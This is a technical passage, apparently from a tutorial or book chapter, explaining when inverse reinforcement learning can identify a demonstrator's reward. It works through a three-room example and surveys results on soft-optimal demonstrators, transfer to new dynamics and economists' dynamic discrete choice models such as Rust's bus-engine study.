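Cao and colleagues proved that this formula gives every reward that fits the policy. As with an optimal demonstrator, an observer can choose any number for V in each state and calculate r. The chosen numbers are then the true values for that reward. The proof requires every probability to be above zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

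The formula resembles the one for an optimal demonstrator, with λ log π(a | s) in place of the unknown gap. As with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the probabilities determine the sizes of the gaps, and only the values V remain free. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards and n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n unknowns, one per state. (Economists had an equivalent result earlier, which a later section describes.)

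### The three rooms again

Suppose λ is 1 and γ is 0.9. Long recordings show that the demonstrator goes east from the Hall 80 per cent of the time, stays in the East room 80 per cent of the time, and stays in the West room half the time. The table gives two of the rewards that fit this behaviour. The first sets V to zero everywhere, and the second depends only on the room.

| Room | Action | Probability | Reward with V = 0 | Reward by room |
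|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | East | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Hall | West | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 |
| East | Stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.54 |
| East | Back | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.54 |
| West | Stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.92 |
| West | Back | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.92 |

With V = 0, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. Like the commuter who takes the bus because she likes doing what she does, this demonstrator has no goal beyond its own habits. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator in a similar way, as if it cared only about immediate rewards.

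The two columns differ only by potential shaping, so an agent that receives no entropy bonus also behaves the same under both. It goes east, stays in the East room, and leaves the West room if it starts there. For this agent, leaving the West room is better by 0.42 than staying one more step, even though the demonstrator is equally likely to do either.

This is because the demonstrator's Q-values include its future entropy bonuses. It collects an average bonus of 0.69 per step in the West room, where its choices are most spread out, and 0.50 in the other rooms. An agent without the bonus lacks this reason to stay in the West room.

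If an observer instead assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, equal probabilities mean equal Q-values for an agent that makes no mistakes afterwards. So d is 0, and an optimal agent would be indifferent between staying and leaving. Both observers have the same recordings and know all the probabilities exactly. They predict different default behaviour only because they disagree about why the demonstrator randomises.

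### If the reward depends only on the room

Now suppose the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room. Both actions in a room must then have the same reward, which gives three equations:

- log(0.8/0.2) = 0.9 [V(East) − V(West)]
- log(0.8/0.2) = 0.9 [V(East) − V(Hall)]
- log(0.5/0.5) = 0.9 [V(West) − V(Hall)]

The East room's value is therefore 1.54 higher than the values of the other two rooms, which are equal. Putting these values into the formula gives the last column of the table, where the East room's reward is 1.54 higher than the Hall's and the West room's is 0.92 higher than the Hall's. The Hall has the same value as the West room despite its lower reward because it is one step closer to the East room.

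The rewards are now determined except for an additive constant. On the earlier scale, where the Hall's reward is 0 and the East room's is 1, the West room's reward w is 0.59, whereas recordings of an optimal demonstrator were compatible with any w up to 1. An observer who doesn't know λ can determine the reward differences only as multiples of λ, but still finds that w is 0.59.

There are three equations but only two independent differences in value, so the demonstrator's probabilities must satisfy a consistency condition. Let the log-odds of an action be the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the alternative. Then

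log-odds of east in the Hall = log-odds of staying in the East room − log-odds of staying in the West room.

Here the condition is 1.39 = 1.39 − 0, which holds. Neither λ nor γ appears in the condition, so an observer can test it without knowing them. If the demonstrator stayed in the West room 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, it would have to go east from the Hall 63 per cent of the time for a reward that depends only on the room to fit. If it still went east 80 per cent of the time, no such reward would fit.

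A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The reward may depend on the action, or the demonstrator may not be soft-optimal. If the observer allows rewards that depend on the action, no test is possible in a single environment, because the formula gives a reward for any policy that assigns every action a positive probability. When the condition fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that come closest to satisfying all the equations. In the 70 per cent example, the resulting reward differs by 0.28 between the two actions in each room.

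They also give conditions for other environments. A state-only reward fits if and only if some V satisfies every equation of this kind, one for each state and pair of actions. The reward is then unique up to a constant if and only if adding a constant to V is the only change that keeps the equations satisfied.

When moves are certain, we can check uniqueness by linking any two states that the demonstrator could reach in one step from the same state. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if these links join all the states together. In the building, the East and West rooms are linked because the demonstrator can reach both from the Hall. The East room is also linked to the Hall, because a demonstrator in the East room can stay there or go back to the Hall.

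If staying were impossible, the demonstrator's behaviour would not fix the Hall's reward relative to the other rooms' rewards. An observer could add 0.9 to the Hall's reward and subtract 1 from each other room's reward without changing any choice, because every visit to the Hall would be followed by a visit to one of the other rooms.

### When the demonstrator has a deadline

A deadline can make even an action-dependent reward identifiable. Suppose each run starts in the Hall and lasts three steps, and the reward for an action is the same at every step. On the last step, the demonstrator has no later rewards to consider, so the log-odds of the two actions in each room give the difference between their immediate rewards.

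On the second step, the demonstrator is in the East or West room and faces the same immediate rewards, but it must now also consider where it will take its last step. Any change in its log-odds between the two steps shows the difference in value between the rooms it could go to next. The observer then knows the last-step values of all three rooms up to a constant, and can use the formula to find all six rewards up to a constant.

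*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two degrees of identifiability in this setting. An environment is *weakly identifiable* if the observer can recover the total reward of every path from a given start, up to a constant. It is *strongly identifiable* if the observer can recover the reward of every action, up to a constant.

They proved that weak identifiability always holds if each action has a certain outcome and the starting state is fixed. Then the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (with λ = 1), so the observer can compare the frequencies of two paths to work out how much their total rewards differ. To recover individual rewards from these totals, the observer needs paths that combine the actions in sufficiently different ways.

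Even weak identifiability can fail when actions have uncertain outcomes. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The demonstrator can't influence where it goes, so it chooses actions at random to collect the entropy bonus, as it would if all states had the same reward.

Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to moves with uncertain outcomes. They showed that strong identifiability requires that, after some fixed number of steps, the demonstrator could be in any state. This condition is not sufficient, because the actions must also affect how long the demonstrator spends in each state. For the building, their general theorem guarantees success with seven or more steps, although three are enough.

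Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, use linear algebra to answer these questions. They put the logarithms of all the observed probabilities in one vector and check whether it is a linear combination of the columns of a matrix built from the transition rule. If it isn't, no reward that stays the same over time can explain the policy. A related calculation shows whether the reward is unique up to a constant, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

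They tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with a deadline of 15 steps, where moves sometimes fail and leave the agent in a random neighbouring cell or in the same one. The reward was identifiable from any starting cell. When they removed the chance of staying in the same cell, the reward was no longer identifiable. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes the colour of the agent's cell, so a bonus on the black cells and a penalty on the white ones can cancel out.

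Identification in these cases depends on the reward staying the same from step to step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the closed formula for rewards that may change over time. With such rewards, the observer can again choose any number for each state at each step. Observing the demonstrator in a second environment or with a second discount factor is another way to remove this freedom, as the next section discusses.

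### What unlimited recordings leave open

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the action probabilities in every state, which fails if the demonstrator cannot reach some states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a theorem that covers this case for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The states and actions can be finite or continuous, with positions and steering angles as examples of the continuous kind.

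A function h can be added to a reward without changing the probabilities of the soft-optimal demonstrator's paths exactly when h is the sum of two parts. The first is potential shaping, with a potential that may vary from step to step. The second is zero, with probability one, at every state and action the demonstrator encounters. It can take any value elsewhere, because the demonstrator never collects it there.

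On its own, the second part could be large. For an optimal demonstrator, it would include the whole West room. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that all soft-optimal demonstrators in the same environment, whatever their (bounded) rewards, have the same events of probability zero. With finitely many states and actions, this means that they all reach every state that any policy can reach. The second part therefore covers only states that no policy reaches. (With continuous actions, it also covers such things as one exact steering angle, which a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses with probability zero.)

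In the five-step walk through the building, a soft-optimal demonstrator can visit 12 of the 15 room-step pairs, compared with 5 for an optimal one. No one who starts in the Hall can reach the other three, which are the East and West rooms at step 1 and the Hall at step 2. Rewards at these three pairs don't affect any choice unless a later agent starts in a different room or someone changes the doors.

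The soft-optimality assumption removes almost all of the unspecified-policy freedom without necessarily giving the observer any new data. It implies that the missing observations would arrive if the recording went on for long enough. For example, if the demonstrator goes east in all of a thousand recordings, no one has seen it in the West room. An observer who assumes an optimal demonstrator concludes that any behaviour there is possible, while one who assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator concludes that it will eventually go west and reveal its preferences there.

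### What a finite recording shows

How long this takes depends heavily on λ. If the demonstrator has the room rewards from the table but λ is 0.2 instead of 1, it goes west from the Hall about once in 7,600 visits. The chance that it never goes west in 1,000 short runs is about 88 per cent, so most observers with that many runs would know no more about the West room than if the demonstrator were optimal.

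A few visits help only a little. With λ = 1 and equal probabilities in the West room, the demonstrator makes the same choice on all of its first four visits with probability 1/8. An observer who estimates the probabilities from counts alone would then conclude that the other choice is infinitely bad.

Recent statistical results are more encouraging about the average error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as distance or travel time, and estimate the weights from n recorded runs. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Earlier bounds, on a related measure of error, shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. Unlike some earlier results, theirs doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state reasonably often.

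It doesn't need this requirement because it measures an error by how much the error would change the demonstrator's choices, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. If one feature matters only in the West room and the demonstrator gets there in one run out of 7,600, even a large error in that feature's weight barely counts. The observer would need about 7,600 times as many runs to estimate that weight as precisely as if every run had started in the West room. The guarantee also applies only above a minimum number of runs, which grows when some features rarely matter.

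The 1/n rate still holds when no reward in the chosen class fits the demonstrator. The estimate then converges to the best-fitting reward in the class, which may imply different choices from the demonstrator's.

They also show that restricting the class of rewards distinguishes this method from copying. If the observer allows the logarithm of every candidate policy as a reward, inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage over direct fitting when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated.

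Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method that first estimates the demonstrator's policy and then chooses V to give the reward with the smallest average square among all those that fit the policy. The average weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the demonstrator's behaviour. This choice is unique, but they stress that it only selects one representative of the rewards that fit and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

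In the building with λ = 1, their rule gives −0.37 for going east from the Hall and −0.76 for going west. If the demonstrator's true reward depends only on the room, these two numbers should be equal. More data would make the estimate converge to −0.37 and −0.76, not to the true reward.

Their error measure also weights errors by the demonstrator's frequencies. With λ = 0.2, the demonstrator spends about one step in seven million in the West room, so an estimate that was wrong by 10 for both actions there would add only about 0.000015 to the average squared error. A small error is good evidence that the estimate is accurate in the rooms the demonstrator often visits, but the estimated default behaviour could still be completely wrong elsewhere.

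Without a short list of features, learning is slower. Belomestny and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator's Q-values vary smoothly across a continuous state space. If smoothness here means that nearby states have similar Q-values, and each state consists of eight numbers, the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the recording's length. Halving the squared error therefore takes about 32 times as much data. They prove that no method can do much better under these conditions.

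They also require every action's probability to stay above some minimum. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of one over this minimum, so fairly rare actions are not a serious problem. An action the demonstrator never takes violates the assumption.

### If the demonstrator never randomises

A deterministic demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, so the other actions have probability zero. The closed formula then gives those actions a reward of minus infinity, and no finite reward fits its behaviour exactly for any λ above zero.

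In theory, the gaps remain identifiable for every positive λ, but a very small λ makes them hard to estimate in practice. An action with a gap of 1 is less likely than the best action by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 150 for λ = 0.2, 22,000 for λ = 0.1 and 485 million for λ = 0.05. The observer estimates the gap from how often the demonstrator takes the worse action. As λ shrinks, that action soon becomes too rare to observe, and at λ = 0 the demonstrator never takes it.

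Software usually avoids infinite values by setting a minimum probability. Suppose the demonstrator always goes east and the observer sets the minimum at 0.01. With λ = 1, the estimated gap for going west is log 99, or 4.6. With a minimum of 0.001, it is 6.9. The demonstrator behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's choice of minimum.

The observer also has to choose action probabilities for the West room, where there are no recordings. If it chooses equal probabilities, which seem neutral, and sets a minimum of 0.01 in the other two rooms, an agent that optimises the resulting reward without an entropy bonus values leaving the West room 0.61 more than staying one more step. Leaving would be the wrong choice if the demonstrator's true reward were B from the earlier example, under which staying is best, and no recording of that demonstrator starting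 in the Hall would reveal the mistake.

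## Learned rewards moved to a new maze or a damaged robot

Rewards A and C prescribe the same action in every room of the three-room building. They differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of 10 in the West room. Suppose the only change to the building is that the Hall's west door now opens into the East room.

Under A, the agent still goes east and stays there, for a return of 0. Under C, going west earns 8 and no longer leads to the room where the agent would lose it again. The agent loses only 1 by walking back to the Hall, so it keeps moving between the Hall and the East room to collect the 8, for a return of (8 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.81) = 37.4. This behaviour loses 1 on every step under A.

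Other changes to the building do not cause this harm. The table shows the return, measured by A, of agents that start in the Hall and plan with each reward.

| Building | Planning with A | Planning with B | Planning with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| East door locked | −5.3 | −10 | −5.3 |
| West door leads to the East room | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Locking a door removes an action, but the remaining actions lead where they did before, so the bonuses in C still cancel. B differs from A only inside the West room, and an agent starting in the Hall can no longer reach that room once the west door leads elsewhere.

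C fails because it gives a bonus for the action of going west. If the bonus were for arriving in the West room instead, C would not fail, because the shaping theorem holds for any transition rule. But the observer can't rely on this. Going through the west door and arriving in the East room was impossible in the original building, so the recordings are consistent with any reward for it.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

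Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) made the same argument in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a three-state example. Swapping the destinations of two actions turns an endless series of gains into an endless series of losses. To avoid this, they learn the shaping separately and discard it.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is one of the classifier methods discussed earlier. The output of its classifier is

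D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's reward, log D − log(1 − D), then simplifies to f − log π(a | s), which is f plus an entropy bonus. Once the agent copies the demonstrator perfectly, D is 1/2 everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. With λ = 1, this is the advantage gap with a minus sign. Without further restrictions, the method therefore learns a fully shaped reward that contains no more information than the policy.

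Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g depends only on the current state and h absorbs the shaping. After training, they discard h and use g as the reward.

To see why this works, suppose that moves are certain and the true reward r depends only on the state. The ideal f is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

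g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left-hand side doesn't depend on where the agent goes next, so V − h must be the same in all states that the agent can reach in one step from s. This links those states to one another. If such links connect all the states, V − h is constant everywhere, and g equals the true reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues call this linking condition *decomposability*, and the three-room building in the previous section satisfied it.

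They also state that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is true of rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If two actions lead to the same place, a state-only true reward makes them equally good, so the learned reward must too. But their theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it does not hold for those. For example, adding a bonus for entering a room and a matching deduction for leaving it to the true reward still gives the right policy under all dynamics, even though the resulting reward also depends on the next state.

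### The altered maze and the disabled robot

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent using it behaved optimally under new transition probabilities. A version whose reward could depend on the action learned a shaped reward, and its agent did only slightly better than random under the new probabilities.

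In the next experiment, a point had to move through a small maze to a goal, going left around a wall during training and right around it during testing. Only agents using rewards from the state-only version of the method reached the goal consistently. Action-dependent rewards led agents along the old path, which was now blocked. A copied policy scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole runs instead of single steps, scored about −40 with either kind of reward.

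The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". It first learned to run with all its legs working. The experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn to face forward and crawl with its hind legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What the disabled robot used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from Fu and colleagues' method | 130.3 |
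| State-only reward from GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| Action-dependent reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the undamaged robot | −58.8 |

The learned reward produced a gait that appeared in no demonstration, but it achieved only about 41 per cent of the true reward's score. Restricting the reward to states was necessary, because the action-dependent version of Fu and colleagues' method could not make the robot move forward. The restriction was not enough by itself, as the GAN-GCL result shows.

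Restricting the reward to depend only on state can lower performance when nothing changes between training and test. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while the action-dependent version scored 1,840.

### When a state-only reward is not enough

A reward that depends only on the state can't describe some preferences. At the bridge, the road and the towpath both lead to the office, so any state-only reward makes them equally good. With such a reward, a soft-optimal commuter would take the road 50 per cent of the time, instead of the 73 per cent we calculated from her true reward with λ = 1.

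Poorly connected environments cause a different problem. If the agent can't stay in any of the three rooms, its behaviour doesn't fix the Hall's reward relative to the others. For example, if the true rewards are 0 in the Hall, 1 in the East room and 0.5 in the West room, then rewards of 1.8, −1 and −1.5 fit its behaviour equally well. If a new rule allows staying, an agent with the true rewards settles in the East room, but one with the other rewards stays in the Hall.

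Random outcomes complicate the linking condition. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues did not state precisely what role the agent's choice of action plays in it. If the only action can lead to any state, all the states look linked, but the demonstrator makes no choices for an observer to learn from. In Cao and colleagues' corrected version, linking is the right test if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Otherwise the observer has to check the transition matrices directly.

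### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

An observer who doesn't want to assume a state-only reward can collect demonstrations in more than one environment. Amin and Singh's lever experiments did this for an experimenter who could build any environment. When the experimenter has to choose from a fixed list, they suggest always picking the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards. If the best possible strategy is sure to eliminate a certain volume in n experiments, this greedy rule comes within ε of that volume in at most n × log(v/ε) experiments, where v is the initial volume of candidates.

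*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who has the same unknown preferences across many tasks. A self-driving car might know the reward for parallel parking but not how much the person minds boxing in the neighbouring cars. If the observer can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, regardless of the number of states.

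More realistically, the tasks come in an order the agent can't control. The agent proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction lets it discard half the ellipsoid and draw a smaller one around the rest. With d unknown rewards, each between −1 and 1, the agent needs at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε) corrections. For a state-only reward in the three-room building, we can set one room's reward to 0, which leaves d = 2, so with ε = 0.01 the limit is 76 corrections, however many tasks follow. The agent may never learn the reward, because if the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration.

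With soft-optimal demonstrators, two environments can be enough even if the reward depends on the action. The single-environment formula leaves the values V free, but Cao and colleagues point out that demonstrations from two environments give two expressions for the same reward:

λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns these equations into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the unknowns form a matrix with 2n columns, and the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, which is its number of independent columns, is 2n − 1.

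The original building and the one with the redirected west door fail this test, because the rank is 4 instead of 5. The two buildings differ only in that door, which leads to the West room in the first and the East room in the second, so comparing them shows how the values of those two rooms differ, but not how either compares with the Hall. C no longer fits, but shaping A with a potential of 10 in the Hall gives a reward D that does. D gives −10 for going east from the Hall, −11 for going west, 8 for going back from the East room and 9 for going back from the West room. We need a third building to rule out D, for example one where the way back from the East room leads to the West room.

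| Building | Planning with A | Planning with C | Planning with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Goes east and stays | Goes east and stays | Goes east and stays |
| West door leads to the East room | Goes east and stays | Shuttles between Hall and East room | Goes east and stays |
| Way back from the East room leads to the West room | Goes east and stays | Goes east and stays | Walks round all three rooms forever |

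Together, recordings from all three buildings determine the reward up to a constant.

A second demonstrator with a different discount factor would have made the extra buildings unnecessary. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in one environment are enough exactly when a state-only reward is unique there, and the original building meets that condition. As shown earlier, this rules out C, because a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 goes west under C but east under A.

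Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. Adding 1 to every reward on rainy days doesn't change the agent's choices, because the agent can't affect the weather. An observer who only wants to predict those choices therefore doesn't need to know about the bonus.

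They therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer. Every reward that fits the demonstrators in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if recordings from the third would not rule out any more rewards. By this test, recordings from the original building and the one with the redirected west door are enough for transfer to a building where the Hall's two doors are swapped, but not to the building that exposes D.

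In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy grid with 400 combinations of position and wind direction. Rolland and colleagues observed four demonstrators under different winds, which did not determine a unique reward but gave one good enough to plan for any other distribution of winds. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for a unique reward, because the firm can't control shocks to its productivity. A reward learned at two low levels of volatility still predicted the firm's investment at a level at least 15 times higher.

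### Environments that are too similar

These rank conditions assume that the observer knows the action probabilities exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly they can fail when the observer has only a finite number of recordings.

Their example has two states, only one of which is rewarding. In the first environment, the next state is random whatever the agent does. The second is similar, except that one action in the unrewarding state raises the probability of remaining there by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is small, both demonstrators choose almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign fits their behaviour almost as well as the true one.

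With β = 0.01 and λ = 1, the demonstrator avoids the worse action 50.2 per cent of the time. An observer would need to see about 130,000 choices in that state to be 95 per cent sure which of the two states is rewarding. Confusing the two matters in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to leave the rewarding state. An agent with the true reward leaves that state on 34 per cent of its visits, and an agent with the reversed reward leaves it on 64 per cent.

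Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments differ. In each environment, the reward changes that count as shaping form a subspace, like a plane through the origin, and they measure the angles between the two subspaces. If the angles are large enough, a reward under which both demonstrators are nearly optimal will transfer to any new dynamics with only a small loss.

They also prove that a reward from a single demonstrator transfers if the dynamics change only slightly. We can see this with C. Suppose the west door leads to the East room with probability p and to the West room otherwise. Going west is then worth −1 + 9p, so the agent still goes east as long as p is below 1/9. With a potential of 100 in the West room instead of 10, p would have to stay below 1/90. How much the dynamics can change before a learned reward fails therefore depends on how much shaping it contains,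 which the observer can't determine from the recordings.

### Choosing which environments to use

Collecting demonstrations often takes more effort than changing the environment. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments so that the observer needs fewer demonstrations.

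For each environment, the method calculates how much the demonstrator's choices would change if the reward changed slightly. Reward changes that count as shaping in that environment don't affect those choices, so demonstrations there can't reveal them. The observer starts by using all the environments in turn. Once its estimate is good enough, it requests each new demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward it knows least well.

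Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. Other environments may have an additional loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

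They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The observer chose from a list of ten environments and received 100 demonstrations in total. Some lists contained environments that were all about equally different from each other, while others mixed similar environments with very different ones. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
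|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed by about the same amount, most of the benefit came from using several instead of one, and taking them in turn worked almost as well as choosing them actively. When they differed by unequal amounts, switching from taking turns to choosing actively reduced the loss more than switching from one environment to all of them in turn. With demonstrations from only one environment, copying the policy transferred better than learning a reward, which does not fit the usual argument that rewards transfer and policies don't.

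With a list of 100 random mazes, active choice without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

The version that did best in these tests skips the warm-up that the guarantee depends on. All the tests used small simulated environments and simulated demonstrators, and the observer knew how random the demonstrators' choices were.

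### Learning the reward and the new policy together

An observer with only one source environment can choose a normalisation and transfer the resulting reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this with limited data.

The estimated values never satisfy the source environment's Bellman equation exactly. If the reward is estimated first and then used for planning, the planner treats the leftover error as part of the reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the Bellman equations of the source and new environments together. To a first approximation, this cancels the effect of the leftover error, but not the effect of errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

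They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 2,500 episodes from the source environment and 25,000 from the new one. At the lowest of three levels of randomness in the new policy, solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the values of patients' states from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment policy hardly improved. Its return was 0.168 below the best possible, compared with 0.171 before. The method is much more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing their treatment.

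The learned reward also depends on the normalisation. In the simulator, Hao and colleagues used the option of giving no treatment to fix the free part of the reward. If an observer makes the wrong assumption about that option, better estimation only brings the learned reward closer to the wrong one.

### When the observer has the wrong model

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows the dynamics of the environment where it watched the demonstrator. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate examine what happens if the observer's transition model or discount factor is slightly wrong.

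To compare two rewards, the method removes any differences due to shaping or next-state redistribution, then scales both rewards to the same size. The distance between the results is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A constant reward, which contains no information about the demonstrator's goals, is 0.5 from any reward that contains some.

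If the observer's transition model is wrong at all, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 can hold for every reward. The same is true if the observer's discount factor is wrong, provided that actions affect what happens next. Both results have been proved for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

The sticky west door shows how a tiny mistake can have a large effect. Suppose the observer believes that the door sticks 10 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 11 per cent. A new reward subtracts 100 from reward A when the door opens and adds 900 when it sticks. In the observer's model, these changes average zero, so the new reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour as well as A does. In the real building, they add an average of 10 to every attempt, and an agent that optimises the new reward keeps trying the west door forever.

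An error in the discount factor works the same way. If the observer believes γ is 0.9, shaping A with a potential of −1,000 in the West room seems harmless. The shaping subtracts 900 when the agent enters and adds 1,000 when it leaves. If γ is really 0.91, the 1,000 is worth 910 at the time of entry, so each visit earns an extra 10.

Both examples need very large rewards to turn a small mistake into a large one. Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so they don't imply that a small mistake usually does this much damage. Limiting the size of the reward rules out the most extreme cases, but the recordings don't show what the limit should be.

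## Bus engine replacement: how economists fix the free part

In the sepsis simulator, Hao and colleagues fixed the free part of the reward by making an assumption about the option of giving no treatment. Economists have used this kind of assumption for the same purpose for decades. Their standard example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust had records of mileage and replacements, and wanted to infer the costs that led to these decisions.

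### The manager's problem

The state is the engine's mileage x, and the actions are keep and replace. Keeping has reward −c(x), where c(x) is the cost of running the bus for a month at that mileage. Replacing resets the mileage to zero and has reward −φ(x) − c(0), where φ(x) is the cost of the replacement and c(0) is the cost of running the bus for a month with a new engine.

Managers don't always replace engines at the same mileage. Rust explains this by saying that the manager knows things the records omit, such as a strange engine noise or a mechanic being free that week. The model represents this hidden information as *taste shocks*, which are random amounts added to the reward of each action and redrawn every month. The manager sees the shocks and takes the action with the highest total of Q and shock. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the manager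 appears to follow a softmax rule to an observer who can't see them.

This is the same rule that a soft-optimal demonstrator follows. The manager often chooses an action partly because its shock is favourable, so the chosen action's shock is positive on average. That average equals λ times the entropy of the manager's choices, which is the soft-optimal demonstrator's bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same Q-values and policy, so no recording can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices. On that reading, the manager is an optimal demonstrator and the observer sees only part of the state.

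### One free number for each state

Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that such records leave one number per state free, even if the economist knows the choice probabilities, the transition rule, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. That number is the value V in the closed formula that Cao and colleagues derived for inverse reinforcement learning 19 years later. With 90 mileage brackets, the economist has 90 free numbers to fix.

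The usual remedy is an *anchor action*, whose reward the economist treats as known in every state and often sets to zero. Rust made the rewards unique in a different way. He assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage, which removes 89 free numbers, and that a fresh engine costs nothing to run, which removes the last one. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) points out that any set of restrictions that makes the rewards unique is equivalent to fixing the rewards of one action in advance.

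### Two anchors for the same engines

Suppose an engine is either fresh or worn. It is worn next month if the manager keeps it and fresh if the manager replaces it. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. The manager replaces 10 per cent of fresh engines and 50 per cent of worn ones.

One economist has seen an invoice and sets the reward for replacing either kind of engine at −4. We call this the price anchor. Another sets the reward for keeping either kind at zero, which we call the keeping anchor.

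Under the keeping anchor, the closed formula for keeping a worn engine is 0 = log 0.5 + V(worn) − 0.9 V(worn), so V(worn) = 6.93. For keeping a fresh engine, it is 0 = log 0.9 + V(fresh) − 0.9 × 6.93, so V(fresh) = 6.34. Putting both values into the formula gives the rewards for replacing. The price anchor works the same way, starting from the replacement entries.

| Engine | Action | Probability | Price anchor | Keeping anchor |
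|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Keep | 0.9 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Fresh | Replace | 0.1 | −4 | −1.67 |
| Worn | Keep | 0.5 | −2.55 | 0 |
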